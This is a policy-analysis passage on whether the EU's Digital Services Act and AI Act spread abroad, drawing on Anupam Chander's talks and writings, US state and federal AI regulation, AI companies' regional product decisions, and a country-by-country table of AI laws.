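Chander suggested at the symposium that the DSA could spread through companies' worldwide practices, through EU trade agreements or through governments that wanted its powers. Husovec and Urban (2024), in *Will the DSA have the Brussels Effect?*, doubt that companies will extend some of its costlier user protections beyond the EU, such as the right to appeal when a platform makes a post less visible, unless a law requires it. A government that copied the enforcement powers but omitted the right to appeal could not count on platforms to offer appeals voluntarily.

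It is hard to find a clear case since 2023 of a government citing the DSA as a source for its own platform law. Brazil's "fake news" bill comes close, with crisis protocols and state-supervised risk mitigation. But Orlando Silva, one of its sponsors, said an older German law, NetzDG, had inspired the drafting group's debates, and the bill stalled after legislators postponed a vote in May 2023. Countries applying to join the EU must align their laws with the DSA as a condition of membership, so they are not examples of the Brussels effect.

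Nigeria issued a code of practice for platforms in 2022, the same year the EU adopted the DSA. The code is therefore weak evidence of copying, but it does show what can go wrong with this kind of law. Paradigm Initiative's *Analysis of the Enforcement of Nigeria's Code of Practice* (2025) criticises the code for lacking precise criteria for "harmful content" and for weak dispute resolution, and calls for independent oversight.

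Chander expects governments to copy the DSA. This is consistent with *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, which credits California with the model for American privacy bills, because the two works are about different lawmakers. American legislators had a model at home, while many other governments followed the GDPR in the hope of easier trade. The EU offers no comparable reward for adopting the DSA, and Chander's forecast depends instead on governments wanting more control over platforms. The GDPR's spread is therefore a poor guide to how widely the DSA will spread, or to which governments will want it.

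## Chander on AI rules, and how far the AI Act has spread

Chander gave his clearest account of AI regulation in *Global AI Meets National Law*, a keynote at a human resources conference in Seoul in October 2023. The slides set out six theses. He started from the laws countries already have.

### Six theses from Seoul

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal information. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on 28 April with a privacy opt-out and an age check. The Garante relied on the GDPR, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

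The case illustrates Chander's thesis that AI is already regulated. A lender that turns women down because they are women breaks the same law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. He concludes that for many concerns about AI, governments need "smart enforcement" more than new statutes. Regulators should not assume that a computer cannot be biased, or that training on millions of data points makes its decisions correct.

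This works better for punishing harm than for preventing it. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, and she cannot compare her result with thousands of others. Chander recognises in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) that companies have reason to exaggerate how well their AI works, and that individual users cannot collect the data to check. The AI Act will instead make the provider assess a hiring system before selling it.

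In the same chapter, Chander argues that AI needs training for local circumstances before companies release it globally. Volvo found that its system for detecting large animals failed to recognise kangaroos, because they jump, and began training it on films of kangaroos beside roads. Chander calls this AI's kangaroo problem. A system that learned to recognise threats in the United States, for example, might miss the context of threats in Myanmar. Companies also release AI too early, because being first attracts publicity and investment. He therefore wants governments to insist on "locally responsible AI".

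That idea poses a problem for the Brussels effect. If a hiring system has to be trained on data from Brazilian applicants before it works properly in Brazil, the company is already paying for a Brazilian version, and leaving European rules out of that version costs little extra.

Trade law limits how governments can pursue local responsibility. The World Trade Organization's treaty on services dates from 1994, but the organization's appeal judges have held that a general promise to open a market can cover later technologies. Chander therefore argues that a country that admits insurance decisions made abroad should also admit those made by foreign AI. The country may regulate these decisions, but it needs a good justification if its size thresholds apply only to foreign companies. The AI Act's extra duties for the most advanced models fall mainly on American developers, so a challenger could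 also question whether those duties are justified.

In his other theses, Chander argues that AI should not be blamed for everything its users do, and gives the example of a lawyer who filed a ChatGPT-written brief citing cases that did not exist. He calls for vigilance against hidden bias and for new law that targets the risks AI newly creates. He also wants a kill switch, and refers here to the paperclip apocalypse, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up the world to do it.

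He had given more practical advice in June 2022 to a commission of jurists working on an AI bill for the Brazilian Senate. He told them that transparency is the easy part. An engineer can inspect an algorithm and find no rule about race, yet the algorithm may have learned from its data to discriminate. Chander recommended that outside researchers test the inputs and outputs, which would require data on race and sex that privacy law may restrict. He was also wary of encouraging government agencies to adopt AI, because he doubted that the systems were ready. He did not mention the EU's proposed Act, although another speaker did.

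Few sources record Chander's direct assessment of the AI Act. Little more than the title is available from his Wuzhen keynote, or from a talk with the same title at Shanghai Jiaotong University. Burman and Chander (2024) discussed platforms in *Anupam Chander on the Challenge of Regulating Free Speech Online*, a Carnegie India podcast, and the episode notes do not mention AI. No substantial comment by him on the Act from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The evidence on the Act's spread comes from other people.

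### Lenient law at home

Chander's older work helps explain why the United States was unlikely to copy the Act. "How Law Made Silicon Valley" (2014) adds law to the usual explanations for Silicon Valley's success, which are investors and universities. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. In 1998 it protected them from copyright damages if they removed infringing material on request. It never passed a general privacy law. European and Asian governments worried more about the risks and gave their own internet companies stricter rules on liability, copyright and privacy. American companies grew under lenient law and then sold their services worldwide.

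The influence of law is hard to separate from that of money, talent and a huge home market. The lesson also applies less directly to AI than it seems to, because the 1996 liability shield covers what other people write. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the shield may not protect AI developers. Still, the article describes a choice that many American politicians want to repeat. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) describes a conference session on the familiar claim that Europe regulates while America innovates.

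By late 2026 that story fitted the United States poorly. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband grants. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the law professor Olivier Sylvain, whom Hendrix (2025) interviewed in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, expected the order to fail in court.

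California had enacted SB 53 that September. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December and said it built on California's. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls the state's influence the "New California Effect". Chander and his co-authors had expected something similar in privacy. Europe had some influence too. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat companies that signed the EU's code of practice as complying with the state's requirements. Colorado came closer to the AI Act with a 2024 law on high-risk systems, but postponed it before it took effect.

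The federal government has also intervened, mostly for security reasons. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not separate Americans from everyone else, so it blocked public access worldwide, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June. This was a clear case of non-divisibility caused by an American rule. In August Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute criticised the White House for keeping secret both its framework for reviewing models' security risks and the results of those reviews.

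American regulators also use older law, as Chander recommends. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks prosecutors need no new laws to pursue AI executives. But enforcement can change with the people in charge. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation.

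### What AI companies changed

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The list did not include the leading Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

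Signing the code does not prove that a company changed anything for users outside Europe. The most likely change is in safety testing. A developer usually trains one model and offers it worldwide, so a test for dangerous capabilities protects a user in Kenya as much as one in Spain. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so the code did not start such practices, though it may make them harder to abandon.

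Finished products are easier to divide by region, and companies have often done so.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months late | Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
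| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | The September 2024 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | GDPR |

These cases show that a developer can withhold a product from Europe and still offer it elsewhere, which is the opposite of what a de facto Brussels effect requires. However, the AI Act was not the main obstacle in any of them, and most of its duties did not yet apply.

Companies sometimes make some changes worldwide and others only in certain places. In April 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users everywhere a way to keep their chats out of training, but it gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data and introduced the age check only in Italy. In January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, X stopped all users from using Grok's account on X to edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. It blocked the generation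 of such images only in countries where they were illegal. The Commission opened an investigation under the DSA that month, but regulators in Britain, Asia and California were also pressing X, so Brussels was not the only cause of the worldwide change.

Most enforcement has likewise come from older or broader laws. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, finds that privacy, data protection and cybersecurity dominate enforcement worldwide, and that rules on automated decisions are growing out of privacy law. Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine. A month later, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the Chinese company replied that European law did not apply to it. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act only since August 2026, so it has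 had little time to complete a case.

Chander was largely right, then, that AI was already regulated in Europe, but there are gaps. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) points out that the DSA covers AI harms on platforms but not standalone chatbots.

### Which governments followed

By early 2026, at least four countries outside the EU had adopted general AI rules that, like the AI Act, impose heavier duties on riskier systems. None had copied the whole Act. The table also includes governments that considered a general law but chose a different approach.

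| Country | Latest major step, to early 2026 | Relation to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law in July 2023; detailed rules in September 2025 | Adapted |
| South Korea | Law passed in December 2024, in force from January 2026 | Adapted, with lighter duties |
| Kazakhstan | Law signed in November 2025 | Adapted |
| Vietnam | Law passed in December 2025, in force from March 2026 | Adapted |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 | Similar bill |
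| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Abandoned |
| Japan | Law passed in May 2025, without penalties | Different approach |
| India | Guidelines in November 2025 | Relies on existing law |
| Australia | National plan in December 2025 | Relies on existing law |

South Korea's adaptation of the AI Act departs a long way from the original. The Korean law sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. But it bans no practices outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The government also promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines.

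Brazil's bill is closer to the European text, with banned uses and duties for high-risk systems. According to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the bill reflects the work of the commission that Chander addressed in 2022. He advised the jurists on testing and never recommended the EU's model, so his address does not make him a source of the bill's European features.

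Other counts differ because they use different definitions. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, treats Peru as the exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. It also reports doubts that Peru can supervise its own rules. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes four Brussels effects, including the Act's direct application to foreign companies. By that definition, the AI Act has had a Brussels effect since its first duties began.

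The AI Act may have so few close copies because it offers no equivalent of an adequacy finding, the trade incentive that Chander credits with spreading privacy law. A Brazilian developer that wants to sell a high-risk system in Germany will have to meet the Act's requirements whatever Brazil's own law says, so Brazil gains little market access by copying it. This is an inference from Chander's work on trade, which he does not appear to have made about AI in print.

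The cost of compliance is another reason for caution. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that poorer countries need alternatives to EU-style AI rules. ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies, but its worry about that cost overlaps with what Chander's team found for the World Bank.

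### How the forecasts have fared

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would spread and others would not. Alex Engler was more doubtful that year in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by Brookings. He expected companies to follow EU rules worldwide for AI inside mass-produced goods and on international platforms, but not for software built for one employer or one country. Neither forecast has been fairly tested, because both focused on the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed. The Commission's original proposal also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and those rules are now the best place to look for an effect on developers.

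Bradford (2025) saw an opening for Europe in America's retreat from AI regulation, and named Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as countries working on AI laws. Canada's bill had already lapsed when she wrote in August, and by the end of the year Australia and India had decided to rely mainly on existing law. Chander recommended that approach in Seoul, although there is no evidence that he influenced either government. Bradford also urged the EU not to abandon its rules out of appeasement or fear. Csernatoni (2025) had warned in May that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility in setting norms, and the Omnibus followed a year later.

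Market power may matter more than credibility. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence? (2025)* compares Europe with the United States and China, and finds the effect less apparent than it was for online shopping and social media. Europe has many AI customers, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the delayed launches show that these developers can make Europeans wait.

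Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers an alternative to asking whether Europe has won, which he calls experimentalist governance. The AI Act is then one approach among several, and governments cooperate and learn from one another without choosing a winner in advance. On this view, South Korea's law would be useful to the EU because it differs. If companies manage high-impact AI well under a maximum fine of $20,000, the EU will have reason to ask whether its own penalties need to be so large.
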